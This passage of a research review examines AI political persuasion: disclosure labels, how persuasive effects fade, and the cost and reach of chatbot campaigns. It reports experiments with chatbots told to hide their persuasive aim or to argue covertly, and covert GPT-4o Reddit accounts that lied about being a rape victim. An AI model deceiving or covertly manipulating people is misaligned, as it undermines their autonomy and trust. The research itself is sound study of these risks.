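The researchers therefore tried several statistical corrections, which all put the loss of support between 1.55 and 1.88 points. The most precise, multiple imputation, fills in missing answers from characteristics such as age, past turnout and neighborhood. It gave an interval of −2.9 to −0.8, which excludes zero. But all the corrections start from the same 12,442 interviews, so they don't independently confirm one another. Most also assume that people who didn't answer had the same opinions as similar people who did. The experiment is strong evidence that the visits didn't help Obama much, but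 weaker evidence that they hurt him.

A small loss is compatible with the other research. When the true effect of campaign contact is near zero, some experiments will find a loss of one or two points by chance. The voters may also have disliked the visit rather than the argument. The estimated loss was largest among infrequent voters, the same group that avoided the survey. Mail on similar themes had no detectable effect on support, although the difference between mail and visits could be due to chance. Guess and Coppock's participants had agreed to take a survey, while a canvasser interrupts people at home. In a swing state in October, most voters had probably already heard the canvassers' economic message, so the visit had little persuasive value to offset the annoyance.

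### AI labels and disclosed intent

Resistance to AI persuasion might depend on whether people know that the messages come from AI. Since August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has required chatbot providers to make sure users know they are dealing with AI.

Knowing that a message came from AI seems to make little difference on its own. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) gave 1,601 Americans a message written by GPT-4o about one of four little-discussed policies, such as paying college athletes. The messages moved support by 9.7 points on a 0–100 scale. Labeling them as the work of an expert AI model changed this by 0.1 points compared with no label (interval −1.7 to 2.0), so a label probably removes less than a fifth of the effect. However, older people responded less to messages labeled as AI-written than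 to messages attributed to a human expert.

*Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes an earlier experiment in which people judged arguments less persuasive when they were labeled as AI-written. Apparently, people can rate an AI's argument lower and still be persuaded by it.

*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) compares an AI label with a fuller disclosure. In July 2026, 1,500 British adults talked with a chatbot that presented itself as outreach from a campaign promoting a policy. One group saw no disclosure, another saw a prominent AI label, and a third saw the label and a card quoting the chatbot's instructions, which told it what to argue for, to use facts and evidence, and to hide its goal of persuading. Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points without disclosure, 13.1 with the label alone and 6.3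 with both the label and the card.

The label disclosed something people already knew, since at least 98 percent in every group said they had talked with an AI. People who saw the card were told that the chatbot's facts had been selected to serve a purpose. They reported arguing against the chatbot more in their heads, by half a point on a seven-point scale, and found the conversation more manipulative. They were not noticeably angrier and didn't leave earlier. This fits the persuasion knowledge model, a theory from consumer research that people become more critical when they recognize an attempt to influence them.

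The participants already knew that a campaign was behind the chatbot, so the instruction to hide its goal may have alarmed them more than the goal itself. Orchinik and Rand (2026) tested a much vaguer warning in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*. They told some participants that language models can be prompted to persuade and may present information selectively. In two experiments with 3,208 Americans, such warnings reduced attitude change by an estimated 48 percent (interval 37 to 59). Also telling participants which side the model would take made no detectable difference, though the estimates were too imprecise to rule out a modest one.

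The estimate of one half is less certain than that interval suggests. The average reduction was 2.1 points and the average change without a warning was 8.4 points, which would make the reduction only a quarter. The averages weight the experiments differently, so neither fraction is exact. The models usually argued against people's starting positions, and extreme answers tend to move toward the middle when people answer again, so some of the measured change may not have been persuasion. A warning cannot prevent that movement, so it may have removed a larger share of the real persuasion than either fraction suggests.

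The warnings did not significantly reduce general trust in AI. Neither project shows whether the protection lasts, and people might learn to ignore a warning that appears before every conversation.

Some people may resist a machine less than a person. In experiments in *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026), participants discussed matters of opinion, such as whether morning or evening exercise is better, with a language model that some believed was a person. Those who believed they were talking with AI argued back less and were persuaded more. In pilot studies, people rated AI as harder to persuade than people, often because they thought it had no real opinions or only fixed ones, so they may have seen little point in arguing. The difference may be limited to low-stakes topics. PsyPost's *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* describes an experiment in which AI conversations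 weakened conspiracy beliefs whether or not people recognized that they were talking with AI.

### Resistance and the response curve

In Bartels's model, a disclosure that halves persuasion at one dose could work in two ways, which would affect a ceiling differently. People might give each piece of information less weight, or they might conclude that the evidence supports a less extreme position than the chatbot claims. The table uses the earlier example of a person at 40, with a certainty of 20, who hears a message pointing to 60. It shows how many points she shifts if disclosure cuts the weight of the information to a third, and how many if it makes her read the message as pointing only to 50.

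| Amount of information | No disclosure | One third of the weight | Message read as pointing to 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 60 | 15.0 | 10.0 | 7.5 |
| 400 | 19.0 | 17.4 | 9.5 |

With an input of 20, the two kinds of resistance reduce persuasion equally. But a persuader can overcome the first by supplying three times as much information, while the second halves the ceiling. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment cannot distinguish them, because it didn't vary how much information the chatbot gave. In both cases more information still increases persuasion, so neither is backlash.

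### Costs to the campaign

People can dislike a campaign's methods even when its message persuades them. When people saw Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's disclosure card, the message still had a positive effect of 6.3 points, but they supported stronger penalties against the campaign. The AI label alone did not increase support for penalties.

Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, asked 1,800 Americans and 1,800 Britons to imagine outreach from a campaign that disagreed with them on an issue they cared about. The researchers randomly varied whether the outreach aimed to inform or persuade, and whether a human or an AI chatbot conducted it. The table gives differences on seven-point scales.

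| Outcome | Persuading instead of informing (US, UK) | AI instead of a human (US, UK) |
|---|---|---|
| Willingness to take part | −0.18, −0.23 | 0.02, −0.03 |
| Perceived threat to freedom | 0.87, 0.79 | 0.19, 0.27 |
| Acceptability | −0.50, −0.57 | −0.58, −0.55 |
| Intention to avoid future campaign contact | 0.42, 0.56 | 0.38, 0.50 |
| Negative view of the organization | 0.38, 0.40 | 0.55, 0.48 |

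All the differences are significant except those for willingness to take part, where only the effect of persuasion in Britain is significant. Using AI did not significantly reduce people's willingness to have the conversation, but it made them more inclined to avoid campaigns in future. People were reacting to an imagined conversation, so these results are weak evidence of what they would actually do. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch expected persuasion by AI to be especially unpopular, but the penalties for persuasion and for AI did not reinforce each other. In Britain, the combined penalty was smaller than the sum of the two on four of six outcomes.

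Backlash is therefore unlikely to limit how much each conversation persuades. People usually move toward the evidence even when it contradicts their views, and conversations with AI still moved people after the chatbot's intent was disclosed. The main evidence that more messaging can reduce persuasion is the experiment in which repeating climate messages lowered support in one group. The effect could still peak at higher doses than these experiments tested. Guess and Coppock, for instance, gave people at most two videos or reports.

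Resistance is more likely to reduce how many people listen than to turn listeners against the message. If a pushier approach makes each conversation 20 percent more persuasive but drives away 25 percent of the audience, total influence falls by 10 percent (1.2 × 0.75 = 0.9). A campaign's total influence could therefore peak and then decline even if no one's views move in the opposite direction. Experiments that pay people to take part mostly miss this loss of audience. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, for instance, required two rounds of conversation before participants could continue the survey.

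## How fast persuasive effects fade

Most of the persuasive effect of a conversation in May usually fades before a November election. The effect of a television advertisement can vanish within a week. Conversations with AI have retained roughly 40 percent of their effect after a month and, in a later study, 14 percent after five to ten months.

### Television advertisements

In January 2006, Texas governor Rick Perry's re-election campaign let researchers randomize the start dates and volume of its television advertising in 18 media markets. *How Large and Long-lasting Are the Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads?* (Gerber, Gimpel and colleagues, 2011) describes about $2 million of television and radio advertising and a daily poll of about 1,000 registered voters. Because start dates and volumes varied randomly, the researchers could separate the effect of each week's advertisements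 from the effect of the previous week's.

According to J-PAL's *The Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads*, TV ads improved Perry's standing by an average of 4.73 percentage points in the weeks they ran. A week later the effect was −0.17 points. The heaviest advertising cost about $3 million a week, or less than $5 per voter persuaded, but those voters returned to their old preferences well before the March primary. The main ad showed Texas landscapes while Perry said he was proud to be a Texan. It gave viewers few specifics to remember, so the effect of a more informative ad might have lasted longer.

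*How Quickly We Forget* (Hill, Lo and colleagues, 2013) estimated day by day how the effect of campaign advertisements fades. The researchers matched about 12,000 interviews from the 2000 presidential campaign with the advertisements that had aired in each person's media market, and did the same for 3,002 people in the 2006 races for governor, Senate and House. In the presidential race, an advertisement shown on the day of the interview had 38 times the effect of one shown in the previous six weeks. Because the advertising was not randomized, the researchers also checked for an effect among people who never watched television news and had probably missed the advertisements. They found none, but this group was only about 7 percent of the sample.

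Hill and colleagues estimate that the half-life, the time in which half of an effect disappears, is about four days for the presidential race and one to two days for the other races. The presidential figure depends heavily on the assumed curve. If a fixed share of the effect disappears each day, the half-life is 11 days. If the loss is fast at first and then slows, which fits the data slightly better, the half-life can be as short as two days. The estimates differ less at the end of the period, when 5 to 10 percent of the effect remains after six weeks.

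They also simulated a six-week campaign in which the average viewer sees two advertisements a day for one candidate and one a day for the other.

| | Presidential race | Lower offices |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of one day's advertising, measured that day (percentage points) | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Half-life | about 4 days | 1 to 2 days |
| Total effect on Election Day (percentage points) | 2.9 | 2.6 |

The totals have margins of error of more than two points, so the true totals could easily differ. But the presidential advertisements had a fifth of the same-day effect and about the same total, because more of each day's effect survived. About half of their total came from the last week and half from the five weeks before it. Hill and colleagues conclude that advertising in lower races wins votes only temporarily. Their example is Meg Whitman, who spent $140 million on her 2010 campaign for governor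 of California, mostly on summer advertising, and lost to an opponent who spent $25 million.

A short-lived change of opinion can still decide a vote. When Hill and colleagues used county election results from 2000 instead of survey answers, advertisements from the day before the election had about 28 times the effect of earlier ones per viewing. Fading therefore protects voters much more from early persuasion than from persuasion just before an election.

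### Why effects fade

Forgetting is the simplest explanation for the fading, although people can forget an argument and keep the opinion it gave them. In laboratory studies that Hill and colleagues describe, participants read a list of a candidate's positions and later judged the candidate by the whole list, including positions they could no longer recall. Psychologists call this online processing because people update an overall opinion as each piece of information arrives. Other people form an opinion from whatever they remember when asked, so a message affects them only as long as they remember it. Hill and colleagues think most viewers form opinions from advertisements in this second way. Gerber and colleagues found that priming, in which a message briefly brings certain thoughts to mind, fits the rapid loss in Texas better than online processing does.

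Later messages can shrink a persuasive effect even if nobody forgets anything. In Bartels's model, the person at 40 with a certainty of 20 moves 6.7 points when she hears ten units of information pointing to 60. If she and an identical person in the control group then both hear 30 units of news pointing to 40, she ends up at 43.3 and the other person at 40, so the effect halves to 3.3 points. The news can shrink the effect without answering the original message, because it gives both people more information to weigh.

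The third explanation is party loyalty, which Kalla and Broockman used, along with competing information, to explain why early campaign contact stops mattering by November. It is less convincing as the main reason advertising's effects fade within days, because forgetting fits two findings better. If loyalty and competing messages were the main causes, effects should fade fastest in a presidential race, where party ties are at least as strong as in other races and advertising is much heavier, but Hill and colleagues found the opposite. Perry's advertisements also lost their effect ten months before the general election, when opponents were probably running few ads.

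A follow-up to the experiment on the 2024 American election tested two of these explanations and found no clear support for either. Lin and colleagues asked participants what they remembered of their conversation with the chatbot and how closely they had followed news about the candidates. People who remembered something kept 17 percentage points more of their change in candidate preference, but the interval runs from −5 to 40. There was also no clear evidence that following the news made the change fade faster.

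Some apparent fading may occur because people overstated their agreement at first out of politeness, rather than because persuasion wore off. Nature Asia (2025) notes that Lin and colleagues' participants knew the AI would try to persuade them.

### Follow-ups of AI conversations

A month after the first *Levers* experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants again about the issues they had discussed with GPT-4o. On the ten issues in the first round of conversations, 36 percent of the immediate effect remained, or about 3 of the original 9 points. On the broader set of issues in the second round, 42 percent remained. In Chen and colleagues' tuition experiment, a similar share remained after five weeks on the yes/no question, but more than half remained on the attitude index, so how much of the effect lasts depends partly on the outcome measured.

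Lin and colleagues waited more than a month and reached 84 percent of their American participants. They estimated that 34 percent of the immediate change in individuals' candidate preference remained (interval 23 to 44), or 25 percent if everyone who didn't return had gone back to their original opinion. Tracking individual changes is more sensitive than comparing the groups again, but it assumes that a lasting change in a person's answer measures a lasting effect of the chatbot. The group comparison gave a similar estimate, 26 percent, which was not distinguishable from zero. The immediate effect was only 2 to 3 points, so a quarter of it is very hard to detect.

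The results for voting intentions were uneven. People who had talked with the pro-Harris chatbot were still 3.0 percentage points more likely to say they would vote for her than people who had talked with the pro-Trump one (interval 0.4 to 5.5). For intentions to vote for Trump, the difference was 0.04 points.

Conspiracy beliefs seem to be an exception. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) found that a conversation with GPT-4 reduced belief by about 20 percent, and that the effect had not shrunk two months later. This may be because people keep hearing arguments on both sides of a policy question, while someone who learns that the main evidence for a conspiracy theory is false may not come across other evidence for it. That explanation is a guess, since the experiment also differed from the political ones in its participants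 and its measure of belief.

The longest follow-up was in September 2026, when Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted the people who had talked with debaters, canvassers, laypeople or AI. In the three attitude experiments, 2,782 participants answered the same questions again, a median of ten months after their conversations.

| Persuader | Immediate effect (points, 0–100) | Effect after 5 to 10 months (points) | 95% interval | Share left |
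|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 | 1.9 | 0.4 to 3.3 | 14% |
| Humans | 7.3 | 0.4 | −1.1 to 1.9 | 5% |

The researchers had not preregistered this follow-up, but people returned at similar rates after talking with AI and with humans. Hackenburg and colleagues argue that an effect lasting this long is hard to explain by participants answering inattentively or trying to please the researchers. That seems right for the 1.9 points that lasted, but it doesn't show how much of the other 11 points was ever a real change of mind.

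About four and a half months after the donation experiment, when the original gifts had already gone to Save the Children, participants received a new £1 bonus. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much of it they gave to the charity. However, AI had originally raised 14.7 pence more than the canvassers, and if that advantage had shrunk to 14 percent of its size, as the effect on attitudes did, it would have been 2.1 pence. The new difference was 1.4 pence, with an interval from −2.2 to 5.0, so the effect on donations may have faded no faster than the effect on attitudes.

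### The shape of the decay curve

If an effect kept shrinking at the rate measured over the first month, almost none of it would remain after ten months. If 39 percent survived each month, the midpoint of the two *Levers* figures, a 12.9-point effect would fall to 5.0 points after one month, 2.0 after two and 0.001 after ten. Some participants returned after only five months, but even then the effect would be 0.1 points, below the bottom of the interval for AI. For 14 percent to remain after ten months, about 82 percent would have to survive each month, twice what the *Levers* experiment found.

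A curve that falls quickly and then flattens can fit both results. Part of the effect may never fade, perhaps because some people updated their overall opinion while others only remembered recent arguments. Or later news may dilute the effect, as in Bartels's model. If everyone receives a steady flow of news that points to their old opinion, the share of the effect left after *t* months is *k*/(*k* + *t*), where *k* depends on how fast the news arrives. The table sets all three curves to 39 percent after one month.

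| Months since the conversation | Same share lost each month | Dilution by steady news | 14% never fades |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39% | 39% | 39% |
| 2 | 15% | 24% | 21% |
| 5 | 0.9% | 11% | 14% |
| 10 | 0.008% | 6% | 14% |

The interval for AI's remaining effect corresponds to 3 to 26 percent of the original effect, so the follow-up doesn't rule out either of the last two curves. Both curves resemble what Hill and colleagues found for presidential advertisements, though they decline over months rather than days.

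This comparison combines two studies that used different models, participants and issues. The conversations in the later study may have kept much more than 39 percent of their initial effect after one month, in which case the loss could have been steady. Questioning the same people after a week, a month and ten months would directly show how the effect fades.

How fast an effect appears to fade also depends on when researchers first measure it. Deep canvassing kept most of its effect for months, but researchers first measured it a week after the conversation, so they would have missed any fast early loss.

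### What repetition could do

Most of these people had one conversation on each issue, while regular users of a chatbot could have many. Suppose that each monthly conversation adds *d* points and that a share *r* of the total survives until the next. The total after each conversation then approaches

*d*/(1 − *r*)

With *d* = 10 and *r* = 0.4, the effect is 10 points after the first conversation, 14 after the second and 15.6 after the third, and it approaches 16.7. Near that limit, it falls to about 6.7 just before each new conversation. Fading alone produces this ceiling, because every conversation still adds its full 10 points. A persuader could raise the ceiling with better or more frequent conversations.

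But this ceiling exists only if the rate of loss is constant. If 14 percent of each conversation's effect never fades, the total reaches about 29 points after a year of monthly conversations and keeps growing by 1.4 points a month until people reach the end of the scale. After fifty conversations, the lasting portion could therefore be the largest part of the total effect, even if it looks negligible after one.

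Both calculations assume that repeated doses add up, which none of these follow-ups tested. Hill and colleagues' totals for advertising rest on the same assumption, since they sum each day's surviving effects. A second conversation might repeat the first one's best arguments or bore the listener. In Bartels's model, information also makes people more certain, so a second ten units would move the person in the example by only 3.3 points. But *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports that, in an experiment with 1,968 participants, conversations with GPT-4 reduced people's confidence in their views for up to 21 days. Less confident people should be easier to persuade the next time.

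Some evidence also suggests that new messages displace old ones. In a study by Mitchell that Hill and colleagues describe, participants learned one position of a fictitious candidate each week and then rated the candidate. Each rating depended mostly on the latest position. If conversations with AI work the same way, a monthly conversation would restore an effect of about 10 points each time but not increase it.

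### Whether better persuasion lasts longer

A more persuasive message could have a larger initial effect that then shrinks by the same share as any other message's, or its effect could also fade more slowly. The elaboration likelihood model predicts that effects fade more slowly when people have thought carefully about the arguments. Hackenburg and colleagues considered whether AI's effects might fade faster than those of human persuaders, because its long, fast messages may leave people little time to think of objections. They found no sign of this.

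There is also no good evidence that the AI effect faded more slowly, although the table shows that it kept 14 percent of its initial size and the human effect kept 5 percent. If the human effect had also kept 14 percent, it would have been 1.0 point, which is well within its interval. AI would then have led by about 0.8 points, which is within the interval for its actual lead of 1.5 points (0.5 to 2.4). The simplest reading is that the AI effect started larger and both effects mostly faded.

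Political ads had bigger effects that faded faster in races for lower offices than in presidential races, and among less educated viewers than among those with a middling level of education. Hill and colleagues suggest that people who care less about a race are easier to persuade and quicker to forget, so the pattern may reflect the audience more than the message.

The effects of written arguments can last longer than those of the Texas advertisements did. *The Long-lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion* (Coppock, Ekins and Kirby, 2018) found that op-eds moved readers' policy views by about 0.5 points on a seven-point scale, or 8 points out of 100, and that the effects persisted for at least a month. But an op-ed on a policy differs from a television advertisement for a governor in many ways besides the quality of its reasoning.

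Strong arguments don't always have lasting effects. Hill and colleagues cite an experiment by Chong and Druckman in which strong arguments about urban growth changed opinions, but most of the change had faded 21 days later. The change lasted only among the small group who scored highest on a test of how much they enjoy thinking.

A proper test would randomly assign people to stronger and weaker versions of the same case and question them again later. The experiment that slowed AI down to human speed came close, since its two versions initially differed by 4.2 points. If 14 percent of that gap remained after ten months, it would be 0.6 points, which is smaller than the margin of error of about one point in the comparison between AI and all the human persuaders. Researchers would have a better chance of seeing a difference after a week or two, before most of the effect has faded.

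## Whether people outside experiments listen

Most experiments on AI persuasion pay people to talk to the chatbot, but a campaign or company has to find people who will do it without being paid. AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) reports David Rand's view that getting people to engage with a persuasive chatbot at all is "a high bar to clear". If few people engage, better arguments add little to a campaign's total influence, even when they work very well on those who do.

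### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups in an eight-week field experiment:

- a chatbot that covertly argued against the participant's existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally
- an unmodified chatbot
- an unmodified chatbot, followed by one openly persuasive conversation

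Eight weeks of covert argument shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation shifted them by 0.36. On a yes/no question about the policy, the effect was 1 percentage point for the covert argument and 21 for the conversation.

The covert effect may be zero. If the groups were equal in size and people's earlier answers explained half the variation in their later ones, the margin of error would be about 0.06 standard deviations. The true effect could then be almost three times the estimate, but even that would be only about a quarter of the open conversation's effect.

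The open conversation had an effect of 21 points, close to the 20 points that chatbots achieved on tuition fees in August 2025. This shows that these people could change their minds about this policy, so neither the participants nor the topic can explain why the covert chatbot had so little effect.

But the experiment tests message quality only indirectly. The covert chatbot waited for users to raise the policy, so its effect depended on how often they did, how much its arguments changed their views, and how much of that change lasted until the end. The open conversation differed in all three respects.

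By a rough calculation, rare exposure alone could explain the covert result if one participant in five discussed the policy once. This assumes that each covert discussion was as persuasive as the open conversation and that its effect then faded along the dilution curve described earlier, with 39 percent left after a month. A discussion at a random time during the eight weeks would on average keep about 47 percent of its effect at the end. If discussions were more common than one per five participants, the covert arguments must have been weaker than the open ones. Researchers could separate the two explanations by having some chatbots, chosen at random, bring up the policy themselves.

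Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the risk to democracies, because a chatbot cannot force its users into an openly persuasive conversation. This conclusion seems right for chatbots that discuss a single economic policy only when users ask about it. But people may ask about candidates much more often in the weeks before an election, which would give a covert chatbot more chances to argue.

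### What a conversation costs

Chen and colleagues counted both of Zaller's steps, receiving a message and accepting it, by estimating what a campaign would pay for each lasting change of opinion:

cost per persuaded voter = cost of reaching one person / lasting effect on that person

In their first experiment, chatbot conversations and a video of a teacher each had an effect of about 5 percentage points after a month. The researchers then paid for conversations in three ways. The costs below include advertising, payments to participants and about five cents of computing per conversation.

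| How they found people | Cost per conversation | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|
| Advertisement on Meta's platforms, no payment | $3.68 | $74 |
| Advertisement on Meta's platforms, offering $1 | $2.64 | $53 |
| Prolific, a platform for paid survey participants | $2.39 | $48 |

Chen and colleagues used YouTube advertisements that viewers cannot skip to represent ordinary campaigning. Campaign professionals put the price of these advertisements in the 2024 election at $50 per thousand views, or five cents per view. The researchers assumed that a video keeps only 1 percent of the effect measured in a survey when it runs as a real advertisement. On that assumption, each view has a lasting effect of 0.05 percentage points, and persuading one voter costs $100.

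That 1 percent, the lowest of the 12 expert guesses described earlier, determines which method looks cheaper. If a view costs five cents and the survey effect is 5 percentage points, the cost per voter is $1 divided by the share of the effect that carries over.

| Share of the survey effect an advertisement keeps | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|
| 1% (their assumption) | $100 |
| 2.1% | $48 |
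| 14% (the experts' median) | $7 |
| 60% (the highest guess) | $1.67 |

Advertisements therefore cost less per persuaded voter than even the cheapest chatbot method if they keep more than about 2 percent of their survey effect. Chen and colleagues chose the low figure because field experiments often find minimal effects and experts tend to overestimate persuasion. But the team assumed that chatbots keep 100 percent, even though the transcripts suggested that Prolific participants were more persuadable or more willing to engage than people who came through Meta. If chatbots also kept 14 percent, they would cost about $340 to $530 per persuaded voter.

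Video would be even cheaper at Google's own prices for these advertisements, $2.70 to $8.10 per thousand views, which are at most a sixth of the professionals' figure. But chatbots have improved. The models that Chen and colleagues tested in August 2025 moved opinion on tuition by 20 percentage points instead of 13. If the same share of that effect lasted, persuading a voter with a chatbot would cost about $31 to $47.

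The $53 figure also counts anyone who wrote at least one message to the chatbot, while the median participant in the survey experiments took four turns. Counting only people who wrote at least two raises the figure to $73.

In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026) cites this research as a sign that persuasion is now very cheap in theory, but argues that getting someone's attention is harder than persuading them. The research supports his point about attention better than his point about price, because the supply of cheap conversations is small. Prolific has about 110,000 active users in the United States, and talking to all of them would win about 5,500 votes. A month of YouTube advertising could reach 42 million people and win 21,000 votes, even if the advertisements had only 1 percent of the effect they had in surveys.

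A *Science* news feature of August 2026 reported that 73 of about 8,000 people agreed to discuss politics with an AI, a figure that appears to come from the $1 offer. These are the 73 people mentioned earlier who wrote at least two messages after seeing the advertisement. Most of the others probably scrolled past it, so the figure doesn't show that 99 percent of people would refuse to talk politics with a chatbot if someone asked them. A campaign might get a lower response rate, though, because a university ran these advertisements and people tend to respond more to universities.

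Because so few people accept an invitation to talk, a covert chatbot that needs no invitation may shift a whole audience more than an open conversation does, despite having a far weaker effect on each participant. If 0.9 percent of an audience accepts an invitation, and the conversation moves those people by 21 percentage points, the audience as a whole moves by about 0.2 points. The chatbot in the covert experiment moved its users by an estimated 1 point. Only someone who controls a chatbot that people already use could try this approach.

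### Text messages in the 2026 midterms

CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes a growing number of American campaigns that used language models to text voters in the 2026 midterm elections. The campaigns gave the models approved material, and the models could hold thousands of conversations a day. Some tried to change voters' minds, while others mainly recorded what voters cared about. Ace Parsi, a Democratic candidate for Congress in West Virginia who described himself as "pretty against AI", used them to help voters feel that his campaign was listening.

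*Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites one campaign's report that 1.7 percent of the voters it targeted replied to its chatbot, and that 10 to 20 percent of those who replied stayed engaged for an hour or more. An hour is a demanding standard, since conversations in the British experiments averaged nine minutes. But the low reply rate alone makes the total effect tiny.

If the campaign texted 100,000 people, 1,700 would reply. Suppose these conversations all worked as well as the ones in Chen and colleagues' first experiment, where the effect was 13 percentage points immediately and 5 points a month later. The campaign would gain 221 supporters at first and keep 85 after a month. Those 85 are less than 0.1% of the people it texted, too few for any election poll to detect. People who reply may also support the campaign already, which would make the gain smaller.

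### The missing-persuasion argument

Tadepalli argues that if every campaign and intelligence agency has access to AI that persuades better than any human, the effects should be visible, and they are not. He concludes that persuasion in experiments does not carry over to the real world, where people can ignore a message and their opinions are firmer than those of study volunteers.

His main evidence comes from the midterms. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated ads, and Republicans spent about 90 percent of that. If the ads had changed many minds, Republicans should have gained late in the campaign and beaten their polls. Instead they lost heavily, and polls in key races underestimated Democrats by about four points.

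However, the experiments in which AI beat human experts tested long, fact-filled conversations with a chatbot, so they don't predict that AI-generated video advertisements will beat ordinary ones. A campaign can use AI to produce a video more cheaply without improving its argument, and viewers can ignore it just as easily.

The effect of somewhat better advertisements would have been too small to see in the election result. At the $200 per vote that Hewitt and colleagues used in their simulations, the Republicans' extra $150 million would buy about 750,000 net votes, or 0.7 percentage points of the margin among 110 million voters. Ordinary advertisements would have bought most of those votes too. If the AI versions were 20 percent more persuasive, AI would have added 0.14 points, a small fraction of a four-point polling error.

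The polls are also a poor test because a poll in October already includes the effects of advertisements from September. Persuasion could help Republicans beat the last polls only if it happened after them. Polls also miss for reasons unrelated to persuasion, such as who agrees to answer and who turns out to vote. And Republicans might have lost by more without the advertisements. To find out, someone would have to run them in randomly chosen places, as Perry's campaign did in Texas.

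Opposing campaigns can also cancel each other out. If both parties' chatbots were equally persuasive and reached the same number of people, the election result would stay the same however persuasive they were. This is less likely with the AI-made advertisements, because Republicans bought most of them. But Democrats could respond with ordinary advertisements, and at least one of the campaigns that used chatbots to text voters was Democratic.

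Tadepalli's evidence on foreign influence operations is more informative about attention. In its first report on operations that used ChatGPT, OpenAI described five, and none scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such campaigns spread. Many operations had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying. They could produce as much fluent text as they wanted but had almost no audience. But the report covers only operations that OpenAI caught, and the models they used were much weaker than today's.

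He also asks whether anyone has seen an anonymous bot account change someone's mind. People are likely to notice the clumsy bots and miss the good ones, so their impressions aren't a fair sample. *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026) describes a counterexample. Researchers from Zurich covertly ran accounts with comments written by GPT-4o on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to challenge their opinions. The accounts appear to have changed minds more successfully than about 98 percent of the forum's users. Contractors at OpenAI had earlier rated the model's written arguments on similar questions at only about the 78th percentile.

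The Reddit accounts told lies that a normal experiment would not allow, such as claiming to be a rape victim, so better reasoning may not explain their success. But they persuaded people who weren't in a paid study and didn't know they were talking to AI. Those people had asked for counterarguments, so the accounts did not have to win their attention. The result fits the idea that AI persuades people well when they want to listen but has little effect otherwise.

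Linch gives more weight to the lack of visible effects than to the experiments, and places current AI's persuasive ability between that of an ordinary person and an ordinary professional. His definition of persuasion includes capturing attention and building relationships, so a text that nobody answers counts against the AI's ability. This definition is reasonable, but it combines getting a reply with persuading the person who replies, and these can change separately. A reply rate of 1.7 percent is no evidence about how persuasive the chatbot is once somebody replies.

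The missing-persuasion argument makes some extreme possibilities unlikely. If AI-made advertisements moved voters by ten percentage points, as some conversations do in experiments, the party that bought nearly all of them would probably not have lost heavily. The election results are compatible with almost any smaller overall effect, including one from chatbots that persuade very well but reach very few people.

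### A month of CNN

Broockman and Kalla tested what can happen when people do pay attention for a long time. In September 2020 they recruited regular Fox News viewers, who had strong and mostly conservative opinions, and paid a randomly chosen subset $15 an hour to watch CNN for up to seven hours a week. They used quizzes to check that these viewers were watching.

After a month, these viewers' beliefs about current events differed from the control group's, and their political attitudes differed to a lesser extent. CNN had not written its coverage to persuade Fox News viewers or tested it on them, so exceptional message quality is unlikely to explain these changes. But watching CNN also replaced some of their Fox News viewing, and the experiment cannot separate the effect of watching more CNN from the effect of watching less Fox News. Most of the changes faded after the payments ended and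 people returned to their old viewing habits.

Still, a canvasser gets a few minutes with a voter, while a participant who watched all the CNN the researchers would pay for watched about 28 hours. That cost up to $420 per person, which no campaign could afford for a whole electorate.

### A better message or a larger audience

The product formula lets us compare improving the message with improving reach. Suppose a campaign texts a million voters, 1.7 percent reply, and the conversations have the same immediate and lasting effects as in the example above.

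| Change | Replies | Immediate effect (percentage points) | Lasting votes gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17,000 | 13.0 | 850 |
| 10 percent better message | 17,000 | 14.3 | 935 |
| Doubled response rate | 34,000 | 13.0 | 1,700 |

The better message gains 85 votes, while doubling the response rate gains 850. The additional people who reply might be less interested or harder to persuade, but doubling the response rate would still win more votes than improving the message as long as the chatbot had more than a tenth of its usual effect on them. To gain 850 votes by improving the message alone, the campaign would need an immediate effect of 26 percentage points, well above the 20-point average for chatbots on tuition in August 2025.

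The response rate also has more room to improve than the persuasive effect. A campaign's 1.7 percent reply rate could in principle rise almost sixtyfold before everyone replied, while an effect of 13 percentage points could rise less than eightfold even if the message won over everyone. Campaigns can't realistically reach either limit.

It is unclear whether the response rate can be raised cheaply. Chen and colleagues spent $3.63 on advertising per conversation when they offered nothing and $0.94 when they offered a dollar, but including the gift cards, the total cost per conversation fell by only 28 percent. They did not randomize the two offers, so some of the difference could be due to chance or timing. The payment may also attract people who type a few words for the dollar and don't read the replies. Of the 102 people who started a paid conversation, 29 stopped after one message.

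## What a ceiling would mean for manipulation risks

A ceiling on what a conversation can achieve would reduce some risks from AI influence much more than others. A campaign gains little from a more persuasive chatbot if hardly anyone replies to its texts, but low response rates don't protect people from a company whose chatbot they already consult every day, or from a fraudster who needs only one employee to say yes.

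### Persuasion and manipulation

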